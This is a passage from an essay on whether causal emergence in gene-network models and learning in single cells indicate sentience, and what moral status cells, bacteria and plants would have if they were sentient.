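### Causal emergence doesn't measure feeling

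Training also increased causal emergence in models of gene networks, meaning that the whole network became a better predictor of its own future relative to its parts. This doesn't show that a mind is forming, because even a pair of genes can have causal emergence.

The idea resembles integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how strongly a system's parts inform one another. But even a supporter of that theory would still need to calculate the theory's own measure, which depends on how the system would respond if someone set its parts to each possible state. The figures for gene networks come only from patterns of activity that happened to occur in simulations. The theory is also highly controversial. Reber and colleagues recount that 124 scholars called it pseudoscience and that other experts defended it. They also object that it would make a shaken beaker of sand conscious,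 because the grains interact as they sort themselves by size.

If causal emergence in the brain always fell when people lost consciousness, it would be a useful indicator of consciousness in brains, but that wouldn't show that other systems with causal emergence are conscious. The brain's use of glucose also usually falls under anaesthesia, yet nobody concludes that a muscle is conscious because it uses a lot of glucose. With a simulated network, it is also unclear whether the computer running the equations or the cell they describe would be having the experience.

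### What would follow for moral status?

A being has moral status if its interests matter for their own sake. If moral status requires sentience, the research on learning in cells gives us little reason to change how we treat them. But if Reber and Baluška were right that cells are sentient, a course of antibiotics would kill vast numbers of sentient beings, and we would have to ask how much each one could suffer.

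Some people think that agency is enough for moral status, even without feelings, but agency can mean different things. Levin says that the core of being a self is the ability to pursue goals, but in the engineering sense of "goal", a thermostat pursues one too. If agency means making plans or acting for reasons, there is no good evidence that any cell has it. An intermediate view is that an organism has interests because its activities keep it alive. A bacterium swimming towards food would then have moral status, and so would a plant. Anyone who holds this view needs to explain how a bacterium's interests weigh against those of the person it is infecting.

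Giving every cell some moral weight in case it is sentient quickly produces unmanageably large totals. A litre of dense bacterial culture can contain a trillion cells. If each had a one-in-a-billion chance of being sentient, the expected number of sentient beings in the culture would be a thousand, and pouring it away would seem a serious moral matter.

In his work on policy, Jonathan Birch argues that people should take precautions when evidence supports a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore. They should act in proportion to the risk, without waiting for certainty, but a bare possibility isn't enough. On present evidence, *Paramecium* and *Stentor* don't seem to meet this test, though well-controlled trace or second-order conditioning in either would be a good reason to reconsider.
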